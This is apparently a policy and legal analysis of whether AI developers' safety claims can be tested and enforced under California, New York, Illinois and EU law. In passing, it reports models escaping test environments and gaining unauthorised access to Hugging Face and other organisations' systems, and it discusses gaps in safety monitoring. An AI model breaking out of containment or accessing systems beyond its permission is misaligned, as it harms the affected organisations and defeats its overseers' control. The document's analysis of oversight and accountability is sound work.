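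Claims about safety practices also vary in whether evidence could prove them false. "We tested the model under constant monitoring" is false if one test session ran without a monitor. But no record could disprove "we take safety seriously", because even a developer that skipped a test could say it had weighed the risks. Courts often dismiss such phrases as vague praise.

OpenAI has made both testable and untestable claims about Astra. On 7 August, it wrote that it had implemented "universal monitoring" for risky actions across all uses of Astra as an agent, including training and evaluation. An auditor could compare the list of Astra's runs with the monitoring logs, and one unmonitored run after that date would disprove the claim. OpenAI's promise in *Path to Astra* to "take the time and do the work needed" is too vague for an auditor to check.

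Even the universal monitoring claim is only about coverage. A monitor could run throughout and still miss every dangerous action, so a claim that monitoring works would need to state a detection rate on known cases.

Developers may already hold records that would prove their claims false. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of a test environment and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Anthropic then searched the transcripts of its own cybersecurity tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* reported that Claude models had reached the internet during tests and gained unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations. Any earlier claim that those tests were isolated would have been false, even if the staff who set them up believed it.

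### What a testable claim has to contain

These cases suggest five details that a reader needs before anyone can test a claim.

- The model version, including its safeguards. OpenAI notes that its published results for Astra's ability to write exploits reflect the access it gives through Daybreak Blue, a programme for defensive security work. A customer who tested the default version might get lower scores without having disproved anything.
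- The protocol, meaning the tasks, harness, effort limit and scoring rule. In *Path to Astra*, OpenAI reported that GPT-5.6 Sol went after forbidden targets in 56 percent of tests modelled on the Hugging Face incident. In its launch post for Astra, OpenAI gave 48 percent for what seems to be a similar test. The difference could come from a correction, a new version of the test or a different test altogether.
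- The date, both of the test and of any threshold it refers to. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists updated thresholds for novel weapons and for automated AI research. According to ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, the CB-2 level once concerned help for moderately resourced teams with expert support, and now requires that a model could replace world-leading specialists. Anthropic calls this a clarification, but "not CB-2" could mean something different before and after it.
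- The uncertainty, including the number of attempts. OpenAI reported that Astra made no attempts on the forbidden targets. If a model does something in none of *n* independent tests, its true rate could still be as high as about 3/*n* at 95 percent confidence. That is 6 percent after 50 tests and 0.3 percent after 1,000.
- Who ran the test, and who could change the report. METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI had to approve the post. METR made no changes to its conclusions as a result, but warned readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

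Citing an outside evaluation can also make a claim seem more thoroughly tested than it was. In the executive summary for Opus 5.5, Anthropic wrote that its internal measures showed no sustained doubling of the pace of development due to AI, and that external testing was consistent with this. METR (2026) examined whether AI had "dramatically accelerated" research at Anthropic, using five tasks and ten business days of access. METR said it did not intend to verify compliance with any specific threshold in Anthropic's policies.

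Anthropic's launch announcement for Opus 5.5 contains a vague claim that it could have made testable. The model, Anthropic wrote, is good at finding and fixing inefficiencies in software. When the company asked it to cut loading times across every page of a web app, it succeeded 39 times out of 40. That is a good start, but the sentence does not define success or give the effort allowed. A full version might read as follows, with the missing details invented:

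> On 15 September 2026, Anthropic staff asked the release version of Claude Opus 5.5 to reduce the loading times of a named web app. They ran 40 attempts from the same starting code, with a limit of two million tokens each. An attempt succeeded if every page loaded at least 20 percent faster and the app still passed its existing tests. Thirty-nine attempts succeeded (95 percent confidence interval: 87 to 99.9 percent).

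Someone with the same app and model could repeat the test, and 25 successes in 40 attempts would be strong evidence against the new claim. That claim is much narrower because it concerns one task on one app, but the original 40 attempts didn't support anything broader.

### Is this precision spurious?

A sceptic could reply that the science of evaluation is too immature for such precision. METR's interval for Sol reached 11,400 hours, and OpenAI's three tests could not establish the level they were meant to measure. The blogger thezvi complains in *Claude Opus 5* that Anthropic's autonomy tests are "fully saturated", meaning that models score too close to the top for the tests to distinguish them, and that the company is "going on vibes". If a test no longer tracks the danger, reporting its result to one decimal place gives readers false confidence, and a law that punished errors in that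 decimal would be misdirected.

This is a good reason not to demand exact conclusions, but developers should still report their procedure. METR gave three scoring rules, three results and two intervals, but declined to endorse any of the numbers. Someone could still show that METR was wrong, for instance by finding honest solutions that it had labelled as cheating. A developer whose tests have saturated can similarly report the scores, admit that they no longer settle the question, and describe the other evidence it used to reach its judgement.

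In its August risk report, Anthropic divides its case about misalignment, the risk that models act against their developer's intentions, into numbered claims, so a critic can attack one without refuting the whole assessment. But several of the claims are that something is "unlikely" or "very unlikely", and if it happened anyway, Anthropic could reply that unlikely things sometimes happen. For such a claim, it is more useful to ask whether Anthropic believed it and what evidence it had at the time.

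## When does US state law hold a developer to its own safety framework?

California can hold a large frontier developer to its own safety framework, but only if the attorney general decides to sue. The state's law, Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), took effect in January 2026. New York's law takes effect on 1 January 2027, and in Illinois the duty to follow a framework begins a year later. Under all three laws, a developer is not liable for a false statement it made reasonably and in good faith. None has a similar exception for a developer that breaks a rule in its own framework, even if it honestly misread the rule.

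### Who has to write a framework, and about what

A company becomes a frontier developer under SB 53 when it starts a training run that it intends to take past 10^26 operations, so the law can apply because of what the company plans, before it has a finished model. A frontier developer counts as large if it and its affiliates together had more than $500 million in revenue in the preceding calendar year. A company that first passes that amount in 2026 therefore becomes a large frontier developer in 2027.

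California requires every large frontier developer to publish a framework on ten topics, including how it sets the thresholds at which a model's capabilities could pose a catastrophic risk, what it does when a model reaches one, how it protects unreleased models from theft, and how it manages the risks of using models inside the company. The Legislature left the answers to the developers. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) wrote in its analysis of the bill that developers have to explain "whether and how" they manage catastrophic risks. For example, one topic is the use of outside evaluators, and a developer might well satisfy the requirement by writing that it uses none.

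Catastrophic risk has a narrow meaning in the statute. It is a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve one of the following:

- expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- a cyberattack, or a crime such as murder or theft, that the model carries out without meaningful human oversight
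- a model evading the control of its developer or user

A fall in a company's share price does not count as damage. A framework does not have to cover a model that gives dangerous medical advice to one patient at a time, however many patients it harms.

### How a company's own text becomes enforceable

A large developer must "write, implement, comply with" and publish its framework, and the penalty clause lists failure to comply with the framework as a separate violation. The words "comply with" require the developer to do what its framework promises, even if the promise concerns a safeguard the legislature had never heard of. If the statute had only required developers to publish a framework, the attorney general would have had to argue that the framework was misleading.

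The idea of holding a company to its own rules is older than AI regulation. In 1982 the criminologist John Braithwaite proposed "enforced self-regulation", in which each company would write its own rules, a government agency would approve them, and the state could punish the company for breaking them. The attraction is that a company knows its own operations better than a regulator does, so it can write rules that suit them.

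Under SB 53, no California agency has to approve a developer's safety framework before it takes effect. The attorney general could sue over a framework that omits a required topic, but would probably struggle to sue over one that covers the topic with a weak rule. SB 53 followed a broader bill, SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, and the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection described SB 53 as "very light-touch".

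A developer can also change its framework without anyone's permission. It must review the framework at least once a year, and if it makes a material modification, it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. The statute sets no standard for the justification.

A developer that drops safeguard X on 1 March and releases a model on 2 March may have until 31 March to publish the change. In the meantime, its published framework would contain a rule it no longer follows. The statute does not settle whether a change takes effect before it is published. A court might hold the developer to the published text, because the framework the developer must comply with is the one it must publish. The developer could reply that the 30-day publication window would be pointless if changes took effect only on publication.

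### Reporting on the framework

A large developer has to publish a transparency report with each new or substantially modified frontier model. The report summarises the developer's assessments of catastrophic risk, their results, the role of outside evaluators, and the other steps the developer took to fulfil its framework. A system card can serve as this report. The developer does not have to include the model's training compute, although that number determines whether the model falls under the law.

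A transparency report is due only when the developer deploys a model to others, and by then its own staff may have used the model for months. Large developers must also send the Office of Emergency Services confidential summaries of the risks from internal use, which partly fill that gap. These summaries are due every three months or on another reasonable schedule that the developer chooses.

Developers may redact published documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They must describe and justify each redaction as far as those concerns allow, and keep the unredacted text for five years, so an investigator could still ask for it.

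### False statements and honest mistakes

SB 53 bans all frontier developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. It also bans large developers, but not smaller ones, from making such statements about whether they have implemented and followed their frameworks.

Both bans exempt statements that are reasonable and made in good faith, so good faith alone isn't enough. A safety team that tells the public its monitoring system works, without ever having looked at the logs, may sincerely believe it, but a court could easily find the statement unreasonable.

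The exception applies only to statements. If the framework required that monitoring system and the system never ran, the developer failed to comply, whatever the team believed. The developer's honesty might still reduce the penalty, which depends on the severity of the violation.

The maximum penalty under SB 53 is $1 million per violation, though some descriptions still give the $10 million figure from an earlier draft. The committee's analysis lists the reduction among the amendments made to address opponents' concerns. Legislators also added the good-faith exception, removed a requirement for independent audits starting in 2030, and took away the attorney general's power to change by regulation which developers the law covers.

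The penalty clause covers only large frontier developers, so a smaller developer that lies about catastrophic risk breaks the law but does not face this penalty. The clause also does not define a violation. If a large developer runs a model for 60 days without a safeguard that its framework requires, the maximum penalty could be $1 million if the lapse counts as one violation, or $60 million if each day counts separately.

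The attorney general can't bring a case without learning of the breach, and California does not routinely inspect developers. Employees may be the most likely source of this information. SB 53 forbids frontier developers from retaliating against staff who assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents when those staff report a violation to the attorney general with reasonable cause. Legislators removed contractors from this protection before the bill passed.

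### New York and Illinois

New York rewrote its Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act before it took effect. According to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), Governor Kathy Hochul signed the original on 19 December 2025 and the amendment on 27 March 2026. The amendment, New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, replaced the original article with one that follows California's law, often word for word.

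Older summaries of the RAISE Act can therefore mislead. One on the legal news site Mondaq gives the original penalties of $10 million and $30 million, though it adds that Hochul's office had announced lower ones. The unsigned *Guide to the RAISE Act* describes a ban on "knowingly" making false statements, which would have required the attorney general to show that the developer knew its statement was false. The amended Act uses California's test instead, so a developer can be liable for a statement it believed but had no reasonable basis for.

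The amended Act is somewhat more demanding than SB 53. A framework must describe "in detail" how the developer handles the ten topics. The developer must report a critical safety incident, such as a loss of control that injures someone, within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California.

The bigger difference is that New York will have a regulator. An office in the Department of Financial Services will collect a disclosure statement from each large developer. It can write rules to implement the Act and may consider additional reporting requirements, such as requiring developers to send it their frameworks. It might be able to make a rule on when a framework revision takes effect. No California agency has that rulemaking power under SB 53, since the Office of Emergency Services can make regulations only to designate federal standards for incident reporting.

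Illinois passed a similar law, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB 315). Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the three states' laws as sharing one template. Illinois's main addition is an annual independent audit, which neither of the other states requires (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). The law firm Cooley (2026) sees this as a move from requiring companies to document how they manage risk to requiring them to show that their processes work.

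Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the developer and the auditor may not have a financial interest in each other, and the audit fee cannot depend on the result. The auditor can see unredacted documents, but the developer may require the auditor to read them on its premises and may restrict note-taking. The auditor reports whether the developer substantially complied, describes any material deviations and the reasons for them, and assesses the developer's internal controls. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy.

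The developer still chooses and pays the auditor, which could make the auditor reluctant to offend it. But an auditor must decide what an ambiguous rule means before reporting whether the developer followed it. An outside auditor in Illinois will therefore have to interpret such rules every year, while in California that might happen only if the attorney general investigates.

The Illinois Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to McDonald Hopkins' *Big tech, meet big oversight*, a law firm's overview. The duties to follow a framework and hire an auditor begin a year later, on 1 January 2028. The ban on false statements has no later starting date, so it seems to apply from 2027. During 2027, Illinois could therefore penalise a developer for lying about whether it follows its framework but not for failing to follow it.

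| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act, as amended) | Illinois (SB 315) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duty to follow the framework | Since January 2026 | From 1 January 2027 | From 1 January 2028 |
| Exception for false statements | Good faith and reasonable | Good faith and reasonable | Good faith and reasonable |
| Similar exception for breaking the framework | None | None | None |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million for the first violation, $3 million for each later one | $1 million for the first violation, $3 million for each later one |
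| Who can sue for it | Attorney general | Attorney general | Attorney general |
| Power to make rules | Only to designate federal standards for incident reporting | Yes, an office in the Department of Financial Services | No general power |
| Independent audit | No | No | Every year |

### Could federal law override these laws?

Congress can pre-empt state laws, or displace them with federal law. SB 53 does not apply to the extent that federal law pre-empts it, or where it strictly conflicts with a contract between a developer and a federal body. The contract exception could matter if, for example, a federal agency bought a model on terms that ruled out a safeguard in the developer's framework.

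Congress had apparently not overridden the state laws by mid-November 2026. In July, McDonald Hopkins said there was no federal action on AI regulation. On 16 November, Reuters' *California takes OpenAI to court over rogue AI behaviour* reported that legislators were still debating federal action, and that some had proposed independent security audits for the most powerful models. A federal audit requirement would not necessarily end the state duties, since that would depend largely on whether Congress said it should.

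Illinois has prepared for a federal law by letting developers follow a state-designated federal standard instead of the state Act, but only if that standard requires audits at least roughly equivalent to the state's own.

### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

A watchdog group accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 about five weeks after the law took effect. On 5 February 2026, OpenAI released the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex and treated it as High in cybersecurity. In its *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI promises not to deploy models that reach a High threshold "until the associated risks that they pose are sufficiently minimized", which leaves a lot to its own judgement.

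The dispute was about a more specific requirement. *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the framework requires special safeguards against misalignment for models with high cybersecurity risk, to prevent them from acting deceptively, sabotaging safety research or hiding their true capabilities. Fortune (2026) later described these as safeguards for large-scale internal deployment, in which the developer itself uses a model widely.

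The Midas Project, a watchdog group, argued that the High classification triggered these safeguards and that OpenAI did not appear to have implemented them before the release. The group's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* also refers to the introduction of OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex* system card, which describes the launch as "activating the associated safeguards" and makes no exception for the ones in dispute.

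OpenAI replied that The Midas Project had misread the framework, though it conceded the wording was "ambiguous". It said it had clarified its intent in the system card, which says the extra safeguards are necessary only when high cyber risk occurs "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for extended periods. The company said that GPT-5.3-Codex had not shown this ability in proxy evaluations and that internal experts had confirmed the result. It told Fortune it was confident it had complied with SB 53.

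Nolan reported several critics' answers. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, wrote that the documents did not look ambiguous to him. The Midas Project argued that OpenAI could not prove the model lacked long-range autonomy, since an earlier, less advanced OpenAI model had already led benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously. It added that even if the rule was unclear, OpenAI should have clarified it before the release. The Midas Project's founder, Tyler Johnston, called the potential violation "especially embarrassing" because SB 53 requires so little. A company may choose its own plan and change it as needed, as long as it doesn't break the plan or lie about it.

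The weakest part of OpenAI's position is that, on its reading of the rule, a mandatory safeguard depends on long-range autonomy, which the company cannot yet measure properly. OpenAI acknowledged that it has no definitive way to assess this ability and relies on proxy tests. When it updated the framework, it also listed long-range autonomy as a "Research Category", an area that did not yet meet its criteria for regular tracking and for which it was still developing evaluations.

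The dispute has apparently had no official outcome. In February the attorney general's office told Fortune that it could not confirm or deny any investigation. The office sued OpenAI in November 2026 over a different matter, the attack on Hugging Face. CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* mentions claims of public nuisance and unfair competition, but not SB 53.

### Who interprets an ambiguous rule?

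SB 53 does not appoint anyone to interpret a developer's framework. The developer interprets it first, because it has to decide what the framework requires before each release. At OpenAI, a group of company leaders called the Safety Advisory Group recommends which safeguards a model needs. The group and other internal experts judged that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked long-range autonomy. If the attorney general disagrees with a developer's interpretation and sues, a court decides. The group's judgement would be evidence of what OpenAI believed, but the statute does not require the court to defer to it.

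A court could ask what OpenAI meant by the rule, or what an ordinary reader would take it to mean. The first approach would help OpenAI if documents from before the release show that its staff had always read the rule as conditional on autonomy. The second seems better, because SB 53 makes developers publish their frameworks so that the public can know how they manage risk, and readers cannot know about a condition that the framework leaves out.

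Similarly, courts often read an ambiguous contract term against the party that drafted it, because the drafter could have been clearer. But courts are reluctant to punish someone who had no fair warning that their conduct was illegal. Lack of warning is a weaker objection when the defendant wrote the rule, though an honest drafter can still miss a second meaning.

In the GPT-5.3-Codex dispute, the choice of reading could decide the case:

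- If the High classification alone triggers the safeguards, and OpenAI did not have them in place, it failed to comply. Its sincere belief in the other reading would not excuse it.
- If the rule also requires long-range autonomy, and the model lacked it, OpenAI complied.
- If the rule requires long-range autonomy, and the model had it after all, OpenAI failed to comply even though its tests suggested otherwise. Its statement that the model had not shown the ability could still be lawful if it was reasonable to trust those tests.

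OpenAI could also argue that the framework's general promise doesn't cover GPT-5.3-Codex. The promise applies to models that "reach" a High threshold, and OpenAI said only that it was treating this model as High. But Sam Altman had announced that the model "hits" High, and OpenAI's reply, as reported by Nolan, relied on an argument about autonomy instead.

The attorney general would also have to show that GPT-5.3-Codex is a frontier model, meaning one trained with more than 10^26 operations. The total includes the compute for any earlier model that OpenAI built the model from. OpenAI does not seem to have disputed that the model qualifies, but it holds the records that would prove it.

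### Can a model report narrow the framework?

OpenAI's answer to The Midas Project holds only if the system card clarified the framework. If the card only explained what the rule had always meant, a court could treat it as evidence of that meaning. The evidence would be stronger if OpenAI had published the explanation earlier. By the time the card appeared, the company had decided to release the model and had an interest in reading the rule narrowly.

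If the card changed the rule, OpenAI had to follow the procedure for a material modification. Counting from the release, it would have had until 7 March to publish a modified framework and a justification. A sentence in a system card doesn't look like a modified framework. OpenAI could argue that it was part of one, since SB 53 defines a framework by its content. Even then, OpenAI would have needed to publish a justification for the change.

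A more general reason not to let a model report narrow a framework is that the developer uses the report to account for the steps it took to follow the framework. If the report could also redefine the framework's rules, a developer could release a model with whatever safeguards it had and then say the framework required no more. Its duty to follow the framework would become only a duty to describe its safeguards truthfully.

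SB 53 lets a developer change its framework without anyone's approval, as long as it makes the change openly. OpenAI can fairly argue that some rules will turn out not to fit, because developers write frameworks before they know what their next models will be able to do, but the law already lets it revise those rules. It can add the autonomy condition in the same way. That condition is a sensible one to want, because a model that is good at hacking but loses track of long tasks may be much less able to sabotage its developer.

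The question came up again in July 2026. Fortune reported that, after OpenAI's models had broken into Hugging Face, some experts questioned whether the company had properly implemented the same misalignment safeguards. OpenAI's critics had first raised the question five months earlier, and apparently neither the attorney general nor a court had yet said what the rule required.

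## How does EU law make notifications and offered commitments binding?

In California, a large developer must follow its safety framework once it has written one. Under the EU's AI Act, a developer's promise becomes binding in its own right only if the European Commission adopts a decision making it binding. Otherwise, the Commission enforces the duties in the Act itself. The Commission has stronger powers than any American state to check a developer's figures, but the Act does not clearly allow it to fine a developer for breaking a binding promise.

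The duties apply to the provider of a model, meaning the company that develops it, or has it developed, and places it on the EU market under its own name.

### From notification to classification

Suppose a provider decides in February to use 3 × 10^25 FLOP to train a model it will sell in the EU. It now knows that the model will pass the 10^25 threshold, so it must notify the Commission within two weeks, even though the run may not reach the threshold for months.

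A provider can use the notification to argue against classification. According to the European Commission, one possible ground is that the model cannot match the most advanced ones. For instance, a provider might show that a faulty training run used 3 × 10^25 FLOP but produced a model no better than one trained with a tenth of that compute.

Making this argument does not suspend the provider's duties. They apply from the moment the model meets the threshold and, if the Commission accepts the argument, continue until the provider learns of the decision. If a training run passes 10^25 FLOP in April and the decision arrives in June, the provider must assess and mitigate the model's risks in April and May whatever the outcome.

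A provider that doesn't notify the Commission risks a fine, and the Commission may also designate its model. The law firm Hannes Snellman's *CHAPTER V* reproduces a recital that lists criteria for designating a model below the compute threshold. These include the quality or size of the training data, the number of users, the model's autonomy and the tools it can use. The Commission may act on its own initiative or after an alert from the scientific panel, a group of independent experts that advises it.

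The compute figure also matters to other companies. In the Commission's view, a company that modifies someone else's model becomes a provider itself if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. For the model in this example, the threshold would be 10^25 FLOP. But the Act does not require the original provider to publish its compute figure, so the other company may have to guess it.

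### Can the provider take its figure back?

A provider can correct a notified figure, but it can't leave the systemic-risk category just by withdrawing the notification. Article 52, which governs the procedure, does not mention withdrawal, and the presumption of systemic risk depends on the compute the provider actually used.

This helps a provider whose plans change. If it stops the run at 8 × 10^24 FLOP, it can show the Commission its records and argue that the model never met the condition. It can do the same if it finds that it counted some operations twice. It would have to explain the mistake, but an overstated figure is unlikely to look like deception, since it brings the provider extra duties.

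It is harder for a provider to back out of a notification if the figure was right but the provider has changed its mind about the risk. Under Article 52, the provider presents its arguments "with its notification". It can request a reassessment later only if the Commission designated the model using the criteria above. The request must give new reasons that have arisen since the designation, and the provider must wait at least six months before making it.

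A provider whose model was placed in the category because of its compute has no equivalent right. If it reports only the compute figure in February and finds in December that the model is much weaker than expected, it can write to the Commission, but Article 52 does not oblige the Commission to reconsider. A provider with any doubt about the classification therefore has reason to contest it when it notifies.

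### What signing the Code of Practice changes

The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice is a voluntary guide to meeting the Act's duties, written by independent experts and published in July 2025. It has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The safety and security chapter is for providers of models with systemic risk. The European Commission reports that most of these providers have signed the Code. OpenAI and Anthropic have signed it.

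Under the safety and security chapter, a signatory writes a framework that explains which levels of risk it will accept and which safeguards each level requires, and undertakes to carry it out. By the time it places a model on the market, it gives a model report to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. In the report, the signatory describes its risk assessment and safeguards and justifies its conclusion that the remaining risk is acceptable.

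Signing the Code makes it easier for a provider to demonstrate compliance. A signatory can point to the measures in the Code, while a provider that hasn't signed must explain why its own methods are adequate, and the Commission assesses the explanation. During the first year, until 2 August 2026, the AI Office also did not treat a signatory that had only partly implemented the Code as having broken its commitments.

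Adherence to the Code is evidence of compliance, but the Commission can still conclude that a signatory's safeguards are too weak. Signatories don't get a presumption of conformity, which would require the Commission to treat them as compliant unless there was evidence to the contrary. The Act reserves that status for providers that follow European harmonised standards, technical standards that the EU's recognised standards bodies write at the Commission's request.

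Breaking the Code does not prove an infringement either. Suppose a signatory promises in its framework not to deploy without safeguard X, then replaces X with a different safeguard without updating the framework. In California, that would breach the duty to follow the framework. In the EU, the Commission would have to show that the signatory no longer met the Act's own duty to mitigate systemic risk, which would be difficult if the new safeguard worked as well as X. The broken promise would help the Commission mainly as evidence that the signatory itself had judged X necessary.

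### From a question to a binding commitment

Under the European Commission's *Article 91*, the Commission can start by requesting a provider's technical documentation or any other information it needs to assess compliance. The request must state its purpose, a deadline and the fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers. A lawyer may reply on the provider's behalf, but the provider remains responsible for the answer.

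The AI Office can evaluate a model itself, or have independent experts do it, if the answers are insufficient or if it wants to investigate systemic risks at EU level. *Article 92* allows the European Commission to request access to the model through a programming interface or other technical means, including source code. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), which sets out the detailed procedure, extends this to the model's weights and the infrastructure that hosts it. The Commission may ask for as much access as the provider's own employees have. It may also require the provider to switch off logging, so that the provider can't see which tests the Commission runs.

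Under the European Commission's *Article 93*, the Commission may then request measures. It can ask a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, or to add safeguards if an evaluation has raised a "serious and substantiated concern" about systemic risk. Before it does so, the AI Office may hold a structured dialogue with the provider, and that dialogue is where a promise can become binding:

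1. The provider of a model with systemic risk offers commitments to implement measures that mitigate a systemic risk at EU level.
2. The Commission decides whether to accept them.
3. If it accepts, it can adopt a decision that makes the commitments binding and declares that there are no further grounds for action.

Accepting a commitment closes the matter for the provider and gives the Commission a safeguard without requiring it to prove an infringement. The provider would then have to implement safeguard X as promised. It could not change that commitment as easily as a developer can change its framework in California, because Article 93 has no procedure for a provider to revise an accepted commitment.

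Few of a developer's public promises could become binding in this way. Anthropic's chief executive, for example, promised in a public post to pace training and deployment. To make that promise binding, Anthropic would have to repeat it to the AI Office in a structured dialogue, as a measure against a particular risk, and the Commission would have little reason to accept it unless it were worded more precisely.

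### What the Commission can fine

The European Commission's *Article 101* lists four grounds for fining a provider. The examples in the table are hypothetical.

| Ground | Example |
|---|---|
| (a) Infringing the relevant provisions of the Act | A provider trains a model past 10^25 FLOP and never notifies the Commission |
| (b) Failing to comply with a request for information, or supplying incorrect, incomplete or misleading information | The Commission asks for cumulative training compute, and the provider gives the figure for pre-training alone |
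| (c) Failing to comply with a measure requested under Article 93 | A provider keeps selling a model after the Commission has asked it to withdraw the model |
| (d) Failing to give access for an evaluation | The Commission asks for the weights, and the provider offers only its public interface |

The maximum fine on every ground is 3 percent of the provider's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A provider can therefore be fined as much for misleading the Commission about a safeguard as for not having one. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* gives a lower maximum, 1 percent or €7.5 million, for refusing information or access, but Article 101 contains no such distinction.

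"Incorrect", "incomplete" and "misleading" in ground (b) cover different faults. If a provider answers 9 × 10^24 FLOP when it logged 1.15 × 10^25, the answer is incorrect. The pre-training figure in the table is incomplete. An answer can also be true but misleading. Suppose the Commission asks how a provider monitors its model, and the provider replies that it checks all customer traffic. If the provider's own staff use the model without monitoring, the reply is misleading.

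Unlike the ban in California, ground (b) does not include the word "materially". The Commission also does not have to show that it relied on the answer. A trivial error could in principle justify a fine, although the Commission must consider the gravity of the infringement and keep the amount proportionate.

All four grounds require the provider to have acted intentionally or negligently. It would be hard to call a provider negligent for a figure that later proved wrong if it had estimated its compute carefully, within the 30 percent margin the Commission allows, and documented its method. The fault requirement also protects a provider that takes reasonable care but still fails to do something the Act requires. California law gives no such defence to a developer that breaks its own framework.

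It is less clear whether ground (b) covers the original notification. Its words about incorrect information could apply to any filing, but they probably apply only to answers to a request, because the same clause begins with requests under Article 91. A provider whose understated compute figure fell below the threshold would still be liable under ground (a), since it had a duty to notify. But a provider that notified 3 × 10^25 FLOP when the true figure was 6 × 10^25 would have a plausible defence, because it had correctly shown that the model met the condition. The Commission can remove the doubt by asking for the figure again under Article 91.

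Before imposing a fine, the Commission must send the provider its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a reply. The reply must also be correct, complete and not misleading. The Court of Justice of the EU can cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

The Commission has five years from the end of the conduct to fine a provider. Each new request for information restarts that period, as do some other steps, but the total can't exceed ten years plus any time the case spends in court. A false answer given in December 2026 could therefore lead to a fine as late as December 2036, not counting any time in court.

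### Is a broken commitment finable?

None of the four grounds mentions breaking a commitment that the Commission has made binding. Ground (c) comes closest, but it concerns measures that the Commission requested, not commitments that the provider offered. Article 93 deals with measures and commitments in separate paragraphs. The implementing regulation is slightly confusing because it refers to measures "requested" under the paragraph on commitments, but it then lists binding commitments separately.

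The Commission could instead rely on ground (a) and argue that a provider that ignores a commitment made binding under Article 93 has infringed that article. This argument is reasonable, because a binding commitment would otherwise have little force. But Article 101 mentions these commitments only as something the Commission must take into account when it sets the amount of a fine, and courts expect a penalty to have a clear legal basis. A fine for the breach alone therefore looks doubtful.

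The Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, expressly allows the European Commission to fine a company that breaches a binding commitment. In April 2024 the Commission opened proceedings over TikTok Lite, an app that rewarded users with points for activities such as watching videos and inviting friends. It suspected that TikTok had launched the rewards programme in France and Spain without first assessing the risk of addiction, especially for children. TikTok offered to withdraw the programme from the EU permanently and not to launch another that would circumvent the withdrawal. On 5 August 2024 the Commission made these commitments binding and closed the case.

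If TikTok brought the programme back, the Commission could fine it up to 6 percent of its turnover without proving that the rewards were addictive or that the risk assessment had been inadequate. It would only have to show that TikTok had broken its commitment intentionally or negligently. An AI provider that removed a promised safeguard could argue that the Commission still had to prove an infringement of the AI Act. TikTok's commitment was also easier to check, since anyone with the app could see whether it still offered rewards.

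The Commission would still have other ways to respond to the AI provider:

- It could reopen proceedings that it had closed. The implementing regulation lists broken commitments as a reason for doing so.
- It could try to show that the provider, without safeguard X, no longer met its duty to mitigate systemic risk. That would be an infringement under ground (a), and the Commission would have to take the broken commitment into account in setting the fine.
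- It could request that the provider restrict or withdraw the model. A provider that refused would be liable under ground (c).

The Commission may also reopen proceedings if its decision to close them was based on incomplete, incorrect or misleading information, whether or not the provider was at fault. For example, if the Commission closes a case because a provider says a safeguard blocks 95 percent of attacks, and later tests show 60 percent, it can reopen the case even if the provider honestly believed the first figure. A provider therefore has a reason to state its uncertainty when it asks the Commission to close a case.

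The Commission can order interim measures before it opens proceedings if there is initial evidence of an infringement and an urgent risk of serious damage, for example to health or safety. These measures can keep a model off the market. A provider might challenge this power, because the Commission created it in a regulation whose stated legal basis covers the arrangements for evaluations and the procedure for fines. Article 101 also does not list disobeying an interim order as a ground for a fine.

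### Enforcement up to December 2026

The Commission gained its enforcement powers on 2 August 2026, shortly after OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their models had broken into other organisations' systems during tests. Both companies told the Commission before they told the public, according to a Reuters report relayed in Financial Express' *Europe’s stricter AI rules to kick in from August 2*.

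The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* (2026) by Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents AI providers in the EU. *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*, a law firm's note on Mondaq, gives the date as 29 August, but Euractiv had already reported the requests on 26 August in *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*.

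In its requests about safety, the Commission asked how developers protected their models from theft, how much access they gave outside evaluators, and how they monitored models after release. It also asked more than 30 companies about copyright, including some that had not published the required summary of their training data. No question about training compute appears in the published accounts.

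The AI Office titled these letters "Simple request for information", which leaves some doubt about whether a company could ignore one. Euractiv reported that the Commission would first have to send a second request, and could fine the company only if it ignored that one. Mondaq describes a similar distinction for AI systems, the products built on models, where a company need not answer a simple request but can be fined for a false answer. But for models, Article 91 mentions only one kind of request, and it requires the provider to answer.

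In October the inquiry raised the question of whether the Act covers a model still being tested. Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* reports that some legal experts think it covers only models already on the market. A Commission official replied that the Commission would not apply the rules during testing, but they would apply if a model escaped and affected the EU market, as had happened with Hugging Face. The Act exempts research, testing and development before a product reaches the market, as Hardwareluxx's *Hugging-Face-Hack* notes, but it does not exempt tests in real-world conditions.

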